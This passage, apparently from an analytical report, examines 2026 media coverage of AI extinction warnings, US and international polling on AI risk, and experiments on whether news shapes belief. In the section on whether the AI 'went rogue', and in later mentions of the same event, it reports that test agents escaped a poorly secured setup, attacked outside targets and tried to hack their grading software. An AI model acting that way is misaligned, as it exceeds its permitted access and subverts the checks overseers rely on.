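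The linguist Emily Bender makes a related criticism in Prospect. She argues that journalists too readily believe people from the industry, whether those people promise paradise or predict doom, while ignoring critics or confining them to a "sceptics box". She thinks countering the power of technology companies requires many kinds of expertise.

The four reports largely support this. Only the CBS explainer quoted anyone independent of the AI companies. Its two sceptics, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, appear mainly in a section on when superintelligence might arrive, so a reader could think their disagreement was about timing. The Straits Times also called Hubinger a "safety executive", overstating his seniority. CNN described Coxon more carefully, as "relatively junior".

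TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, as writing that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The July letter shows that worry was widespread inside the companies, although someone can sign a call for regulation without expecting extinction. But Hubinger's figure was more than twice the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, even though the survey question had no time limit. None of the four reports mentioned the survey.

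Coxon was a good source on what his colleagues believed, because he had worked with them. His job gave him no special knowledge of whether they were right, which also depends on biology, computer security and politics. LBC's headline blurred this distinction by presenting him as warning that AI could wipe out the human race, but the text of *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) correctly attributes the belief to the people who build AI.

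### Were reporters too credulous?

Technology journalist Karl Bode is harsher in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026). He writes that the press relied on the word of a man who had been at Anthropic for four months to tell the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He complains that Coxon and others supplied "zero evidence".

This is partly wrong about the four reports examined here. None claimed that AI had become conscious or that today's models were about to kill anyone. Bode's figure of four months is right but leaves out Coxon's earlier work at OpenAI.

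The complaint about evidence is stronger. In the CBS interview, Coxon said that people already connect ChatGPT to their light bulbs and asked viewers to imagine that the AI refused to turn on the light. He then moved to bioweapons and an AI "doing God knows what". The article did not supply the missing steps between the light bulb and the end of humanity. When CNN asked for a scenario, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked, in effect, whether that was all.

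That question would have been useful, and it had a serious answer. The attack showed that agents could pursue a goal by means their developers did not want, and Coxon argued that more capable agents with the same fault would be harder to stop, though this is still a forecast. Four days later, Amodei described the next stage in more detail in an essay, but the damage he quantified was hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction.

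Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but gives a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of the thinking inside two leading companies. The coverage rarely included this position. Talking Points Memo, which quotes him in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, doubts that anybody has a basis for the percentages and criticises left-leaning commentators who dismissed the warnings by reflex. Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

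### Did the AI "go rogue"?

Ball also objects to reporters writing that a model "went rogue" in the Hugging Face attack, because the phrase blames the machine and leaves out the company that was testing it. He cites Mitchell, who says that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball adds that the engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

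The CBS explainer used the phrase he dislikes. It quoted Mitchell on AI's abilities and benefits but left out her account of OpenAI's security. Without that account, readers are likely to picture a rogue machine and think of a ban or a scientific breakthrough, rather than the inspections and fines that a badly secured test would suggest.

Mitchell's explanation and Amodei's can both be true, and a complete report needed to include both. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked outside targets and tried to hack the software that graded their performance.

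### Distraction and commercial motive

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues that regulation built around "a future fantasy" draws attention away from those who already hold power. Other critics listed harms they thought deserved the coverage, such as fraud, deepfakes and data centres' energy use.

The four reports only partly support the claim that extinction crowded out other subjects. They mention jobs, scams, surveillance and cyberattacks, mostly in passing, and none discusses discrimination or energy use. But a report about a resignation will naturally concentrate on the reasons for it. Proving the claim would require comparing how many stories about those other subjects appeared before and after 8 September. Experiments can test the separate question of whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms.

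Some critics suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Coxon denied in his thread that this was "a marketing stunt", and he had little to gain from raising Anthropic's value because, according to Mint, he left after four months and employees must stay for six before they own their shares. That argument does not apply to Hubinger or Marks, who still worked there.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) makes a better version of the commercial argument because his does not assume that anyone is lying. Karpf, who has long studied technology executives' manifestos, believes that the concern expressed by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. Requiring every competitor to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs would burden Anthropic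 least. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if they work among much better-paid employees whose jobs they might want. He argues that bank supervisors can do so because they have the government's backing.

Anthropic's leaked share prospectus contained its own warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. This is weak evidence of a publicity stunt, because a prospectus is partly meant to tell investors what could go wrong. But it does show that the company expected to raise money while issuing the warning. Of the four reports, only the one in The Straits Times mentioned that Anthropic was about to go public. It also mentioned that the company had dropped a pledge to stop development if it could not control the risks.

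## What does the public believe about advanced AI risk?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and when a pollster brings up human extinction, most say they are worried about that too. Far fewer think extinction is likely, and very few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. Much of the difference between these results comes from what each pollster asked.

### The polls of 2026

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, several pollsters asked whether AI might threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the highest figure, with 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could do so. Public First, a London research firm polling for Politico, asked how great the risk was. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and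 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about a list of possible consequences of AI, and a third of respondents called human extinction a "high risk", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Other pollsters asked broader questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers fears that AI will act on its own. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI companies and the pace of development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that also covered pace. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates from the summer, before the warnings, and had no question about extinction.

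| Poll | Dates and sample | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Will AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years be positive or negative? | 39% negative, 18% positive, 35% equal |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| | | Should AI development pause or continue? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
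| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Will AI act on its own to harm people? Will people use it to do harm? | Most worry about the first, even more about the second |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
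| | | Which concerns you more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI doing so? | 52% people, 33% autonomous AI |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October, 2,545 adults | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% high |
| AP-NORC | October, US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 73% and 33%. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points in the ABC poll and 3.5 in Annenberg's. Both polls used probability-based panels, whose members are chosen at random rather than signing themselves up.

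### "Concerned" does not mean "likely"

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, but would probably not call the risk high. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore includes many people who think extinction is improbable, and reporting it as the share who expect AI to kill everyone is wrong.

The figure is lower when the question uses a stronger verb. In March 2026, 41% of people told YouGov they were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Some of the gap from Quinnipiac's result may be due to timing, since Quinnipiac published its poll after the September warnings. The figure is lower still when pollsters ask about likelihood. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI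 (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Labels such as "moderate risk" are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what probability people attach to them. An AI researcher who gave the median answer of 5% in the 2023 survey might well choose "moderate", because a 5% chance of extinction is enormous by the standards of aviation or medicine. So the 63% in the Politico poll does not show that the public is more pessimistic than experts.

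People's answers also depend on the time period they are asked about. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, partly to check a recent YouGov survey in which 44% had called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. YouGov had set no time limit. Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The two surveys also offered different answer options, so the time limits may not explain the whole difference.

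Rethink Priorities also asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. This result is more than three years old, and it understated concern about AI even at the time, because a person who gave AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance would have had to choose nuclear war.

How a poll describes AI can change its results. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Two or three months later, a Rethink Priorities survey found that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile, but its own survey also offered a wider choice of answers, which may also explain some of the difference.

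### Few people bring it up themselves

A prompted question measures how people react to a danger that the pollster has just mentioned. To learn how much people think about that danger, pollsters ask which issues matter most to them and see whether AI comes up. In the survey that Jain describes, only 6% of voters listed AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but still left AI off their list. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely. Gallup's pre-election poll gives a similar impression, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war leading voters' priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

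Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", which is one explanation. Another is that they see nobody to vote for. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, and a voter who expects no difference between the candidates on AI has good reason to choose based on healthcare instead. A third possibility is that saying "likely" in a survey takes no effort and commits the respondent to nothing. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, at a time when 46% told YouGov they were concerned that it might end the human race.

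### Slow down, pause or ban?

More Americans want AI to develop more slowly than want it to stop. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News also found that the public wants to slow AI, not halt it. In the Politico poll, which offered only a pause or carrying on, 48% chose the pause, but people who would prefer a slower pace had to choose one of those two options.

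Support for slowing down also depends on how the question is asked. In a March Ipsos poll included in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Six months later, when Reuters and Ipsos asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad, 55% said good and about a third gave no opinion. The wording probably inflated the March figure, because survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them. Opinion could also have softened between the polls, but that would be odd in a month full of warnings. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even larger majority from a Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters preferred a "careful approach" to "rapid advancement", though few people would object to an approach described as careful.

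Public Citizen is a campaign group, and such groups choose which polls to collect and which questions to ask. Two other campaign groups ran their own surveys. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter against superintelligence, polled 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Participants first read a short description of "superhuman AI" from the institute, so the results may not reflect the views of people who hadn't read it.

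The AI Policy Institute, which advocates stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe, depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. A campaigner or an AI company could therefore mislead people about support for a ban by accurately quoting only one of these results.

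Campaign groups' polls on AI regulation in general produce results similar to those of other polls. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Annenberg found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Support for regulation has persisted across more changes in question wording than support for any other policy.

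Rethink Priorities worries that people may give "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot, because the subject is so unfamiliar. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, which provides a partial check. Their answers on AI's expected impact had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. So most people have a real general attitude to AI, though many adjust it. Their views on a specific ban could be much less settled.

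### Which dangers, and who worries

Americans worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, by 52% to 33% in the Quinnipiac poll. This split corresponds to the distinction between misuse and loss of control. The public ranks its priorities in a similar order to the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Extinction ranked last among the reported risks, at 33%.

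People see some benefits in AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected it to have a positive effect on medical research, and 16% expected a negative one. In the summer, only 6% expected a positive effect on personal privacy and data security, and 69% expected a negative one. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally.

General concern rose early and then levelled off. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life in June 2026, compared with 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that increase had happened by 2023. The stable total conceals a change of sides, which Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) documents:

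| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Most of the change since 2023 comes from liberal Democrats, who have become more afraid of AI, and conservative Republicans, who have become less afraid. A plausible explanation is that people take cues from politicians, and President Trump favours fast development. Nothing about the technology explains the split. The parties now differ on extinction too, with 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans in the ABC poll seeing a high risk. The Politico poll, which grouped people by their 2024 vote, found a smaller difference, with 17% on each side saying that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

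The polls contradict each other on age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Pew found no such gap, with 55% of adults under 30 more concerned than excited, about the same as among the oldest. Younger adults were more pessimistic in Annenberg's survey, where 47% of those under 30 expected AI to harm the country, compared with 30% of those over 64. The Pew and Annenberg results are safer to rely on, because the AI Policy Institute recruited likely voters from opt-in panels, and young people who join them may be unusually fond of technology.

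### Beyond the United States

All the polls discussed so far surveyed Americans, and their results may not apply elsewhere, partly because trust in government varies between countries. Of the countries compared in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, the United States had the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI, at 31%, according to a summary by daily.dev. Two countries could be equally worried about AI and still want different policies, because people who trust their regulators can expect them to deal with the problem.

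Job losses worry people in many countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites an international study in which 53% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. It also reports that Japanese respondents opposed using AI to raise children or provide personal care, because they considered the human role morally important. American pollsters rarely ask about such objections.

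People in lower-income countries have more pressing worries than AI. Between March and October 2025, Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name the most important problem facing their nation. Associated Press' *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that 57% of people in Ireland named the economy or the cost of living, as did similar proportions in Nigeria, Zambia and Egypt. About a third of Americans named politics and government. These answers show which problems people think of first, but not whether a Nigerian who names food prices would also call AI dangerous if asked.

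None of these results measures fear of extinction in China or Europe. A proper comparison would need the same question in every country, such as the scale in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which runs from 1, "always an opportunity", to 7, "always a risk". Even that scale would measure only a general attitude to AI, since a Chinese respondent thinking of unemployment and a German thinking of surveillance could both answer 6 without having considered extinction.

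### What people know about AI

People can be worried about AI and confident that they understand it while knowing little about it. For *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 US adults in July 2026 whether each of twelve statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48%. Guessing would have produced about 50% if everyone had to answer "accurate" or "inaccurate". Yet 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Among people who use AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

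Daily use of AI makes people feel informed about it. It may also teach them how to get results, but that is not the same as being informed. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios in which AI might fail. The participants came up with a wider range of possible harms than earlier research had suggested they would. They were less aware of harms from the way companies develop these systems, and the study concludes that someone can use AI competently without knowing about those harms.

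People think AI is better at some tasks than others. In the spring, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, both now and ten years from now. The table shows the share who rated AI somewhat or much better than the professionals.

| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
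| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

For most of these tasks, the public expected almost no progress within a decade. By the summer, 33% of respondents thought AI was better than humans at questions that need complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse, according to a YouGov survey in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026).

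Low expectations of AI are hard to reconcile with fear of extinction, since an AI that still performs worse than doctors and drivers in 2036 would not be a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's respondents, by contrast, seemed to expect dramatic change, and 49% of them thought superhuman AI would arrive within five years. The institute asked about a concept it had just explained to them, while YouGov asked about familiar jobs, so one person could give both answers without noticing that they conflict.

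### Do people who know more worry more?

The evidence points in different directions, mainly because researchers use three substitutes for knowledge: using AI, claiming to understand it, and working with it.

People who use AI a lot tend to be less pessimistic about it. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike it also avoid it, and a single survey cannot separate the two effects. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but the share more concerned than excited stayed at about half, which gives little support to the idea that use reassures people. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were about as likely to be worried (48%) as respondents overall (50%).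 Daily users also scored almost the same as everyone else on the twelve statements, so this comparison cannot show whether knowledge affects worry.

In a YouGov survey from late 2024, reported by MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. The Future of Life Institute likewise found that respondents with more knowledge of AI saw both its benefits and dangers more clearly and wanted tighter safeguards. But the Rutgers results give reason to doubt people's own estimates of what they know. People who follow AI news closely may feel well informed and have read more about extinction without understanding the technology any better.

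In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in technology were concerned that a technology would end humanity, about the same as the 41% of all adults. AI specialists, a much narrower group, are more hopeful than the public, at least about the economy. According to daily.dev's summary of the AI Index, 69% of them expect economic benefits, compared with 21% of the public. This gap is the best evidence that knowledge reduces worry, but specialists also chose their field because they liked it, and many earn their living from it.

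None of these results shows whether people who score higher on a test of knowledge about AI are more or less afraid of extinction, or whether people know how widely experts disagree about that risk. Teachers therefore have no better evidence that lessons about AI will calm pupils than that the lessons will frighten them.

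## Does news coverage change what people believe?

News coverage can change what people say about AI risk, but most of the measured effects are small, and researchers have usually tested for them within minutes. It is much harder to show that coverage changed a whole country's opinion.

After the extinction warnings of September 2026, most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These results don't show that the news caused the worry. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company that summer, the midterm elections were approaching, and data centres were angering their neighbours, who could have turned against AI without reading about extinction.

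Readers' worries can also affect coverage, because editors print more about subjects that already worry their readers. And people who follow AI news closely may have been more worried, or more enthusiastic, about AI before they read any of it. The best way to avoid these problems is to run an experiment that randomly assigns what people read. If the groups are large, they start out alike on average, so a later difference between them should come from the reading.

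### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three such experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All three were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data and could not choose them afterwards to fit the results.

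One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in quality or sensationalism.

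Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged only whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed up likelihood and importance, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. They asked all three questions in the third.

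The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by about that much if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest didn't change. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run. The control group read nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading any five stories about AI.

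Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the claim that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made that claim and told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". If the claim were right, people who had just read about extinction would have cared less about bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Rating of immediate harms after extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
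|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is clearly different from zero after correction for multiple tests, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold after correction. But the larger third experiment tested the same question and found no fall, so the second result is not a sound basis for the claim.

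People in every group, including the one that had read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally. That is odd if they were picturing the end of humanity, but it may only mean that a ten-point scale leaves little room above "very bad".

The experiments are therefore strong evidence that reading about long-term AI risks does not distract people from present ones. They are weaker evidence against distraction in newsrooms and ministries. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but journalists and ministers have limited time, so attention to one subject can displace another. Hoes described the finding modestly in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present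 ones.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard event in March 2026 got much more exposure than five headlines provide. They heard a 13-minute talk and a 35-minute conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then they asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys.

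The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, so a few people switching to the next range can move the median by a whole range. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one, and 6 chose a lower one.

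Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers had not started lower than the others, so they weren't just catching up. A more natural explanation is that people who have heard an argument many times have already made up their minds about it. The fall among experts comes from two people and may mean nothing. After about an hour on the subject, newcomers had also gained the most confidence in their estimates.

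These numbers need to be read with caution. People who attend an evening talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual, and their starting estimate of about 50% was ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The survey instructions also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised estimates. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. There was no comparison group, and although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker and could tell what answer was wanted. The study is decent evidence that a long, direct argument can move people who are new to it, but it provides little evidence about the effect of seeing a headline on a phone.

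In a pilot by Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern after about three minutes of educational material on catastrophic AI risks. But he asked them whether they had become more concerned, and people are poor judges of how their own views have changed. Some may also have said yes to be polite, since they had just been given the material to read.

### The panic that didn't happen

A moral panic is a period in which public debate turns intensely hostile to a group or thing and exaggerates its danger, often with the help of the press. In May 2023, Grady and Castro (2023) said that a moral panic about generative AI was under way. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, they urged lawmakers to hold off on new AI rules until the "hysteria" had passed.

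In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) found no such panic in the Netherlands. They surveyed the same Dutch adults repeatedly between January and October 2023 and collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from the print and online editions of the main Dutch news outlets. They used software to rate the tone of every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT.

They then estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each person had seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the four weeks before the survey, then added up the results. For example, if two newspapers had each run ten articles, someone who read one every day and the other once a week would score 7 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 80. To measure exposure to good or bad news about ChatGPT, they also multiplied each outlet's figure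 by the average tone of its articles.

Awareness of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88% over the period, and the press contributed to this. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with fairly high news exposure would learn about it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure to negative articles did not make people more negative about ChatGPT's effect on society. Their average rating was slightly negative, at 3.6 out of 7, at both the beginning and the end. The tone of the coverage also hardly changed, though the share of negative sentences fell.

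This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody knows which articles people read, and a rough measure of exposure can hide a real effect. The measure was still good enough to detect that people learned of ChatGPT from the news. Averaging the tone of coverage is a harder problem. Research cited in *The guarded engagement loop* finds that negative information affects people more than positive information, so one frightening article might outweigh several dull ones even when the average tone is neutral. Dubèl and colleagues also could not test whether the press can cause a panic, because there was none.

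### Did opinion move in September 2026?

September 2026 looks like a natural test, since the extinction warnings dominated the news for weeks. Few pollsters had asked the same question shortly before. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. These are the closest comparisons:

| Question and pollster | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
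| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, published 30 September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

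The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose three points from August to September, reaching its highest level since the question was first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as the September one, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly four points. The Quinnipiac University Poll describes its own result as "little changed". Both questions are about AI's general effects, so they could miss a rise in fear of extinction among people who already disliked AI.

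YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives a different impression. In the 18–21 September poll it reports, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Concern may well have been rising quickly, but it was already rising before Coxon resigned, and YouGov had earlier reported that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society.

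YouGov also has the best series of polls on extinction itself, and it shows no lasting rise in concern after a famous warning and a great deal of news coverage. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults said they were concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). In May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov asked again in November, 43% were concerned. By late 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs.

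YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports higher figures for 2026. The shares of liberals and conservatives who are worried are now both above the 36% recorded among all adults in late 2024, so concern has probably grown since then. That change took place over nearly two years, which is too long to attribute it to one month's headlines. The split between liberals and conservatives since 2023 is also evidence against a simple effect of coverage, because the warnings reached conservatives too, yet they are no more worried than they were three years ago. Cues from politicians may again explain the split.

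The news may not explain Quinnipiac's finding, published three weeks after the resignation, that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In December 2025, nine months before the warnings, YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Britain is a different country, but the similar result suggests that about this many people will say they are concerned about what AI "could" do, with or without a month of alarming news.

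### Do warnings of extinction move people to act?

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think it is a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives three psychological reasons. People dismiss or avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate compounding growth, so the idea of AI improving itself ever faster feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with a machine takeover. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through years of public warnings, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

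An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Because the method forces people to choose between messages, it ranks them well but doesn't show whether any of them works. A message that ranks last can still persuade many people, and the top message may not lead anyone to act. The test didn't measure whether people signed petitions or wrote to politicians. Each theme had three messages, so one clumsy sentence can also lower a whole theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. Even the result on jobs has a limitation, because people in the focus groups cared about their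 jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

Polls from September 2026 cast doubt on the strongest version of the argument, that much of the public may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. In a Politico poll reported by Blaze Media, most people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and nearly half wanted a pause. People who couldn't engage with the subject would be unlikely to answer this way. But there was no earlier round of the poll to compare with, so it can't show that the warnings persuaded anyone.

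The weaker claim that people can accept the danger and still do nothing about it holds up better. In the voter survey from early summer, most of those who thought extinction from AI was likely still left AI off their list of top issues. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the largest AI safety protest in the world with local meetings about data centres, some of which drew so many people that they had to move outdoors. Unlike the polls, this comparison provides evidence about behaviour. But a proposed data centre also gives people a date, a place and a council that can reject it, so the difference in turnout may be due as much to having a clear way to act as to the message.

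The post also reports that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work. But Trippenbach and colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%. The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to the same question. Until someone explains the difference, the reported fall is poor evidence that warnings backfire.

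Messages about AI risk can start with everyday harms and still include catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious tested messages on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one order worked with every group: present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then the Hugging Face attack, then possible catastrophes. Focus groups are small and cannot show how many people a message would persuade, but the attack may have helped by giving a real example of an abstract danger.

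Style matters too, though the advice on it conflicts. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* recommends vivid stories about individual people. But in the test of 18 messages, a small personal story about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme.

### How long do the effects last?

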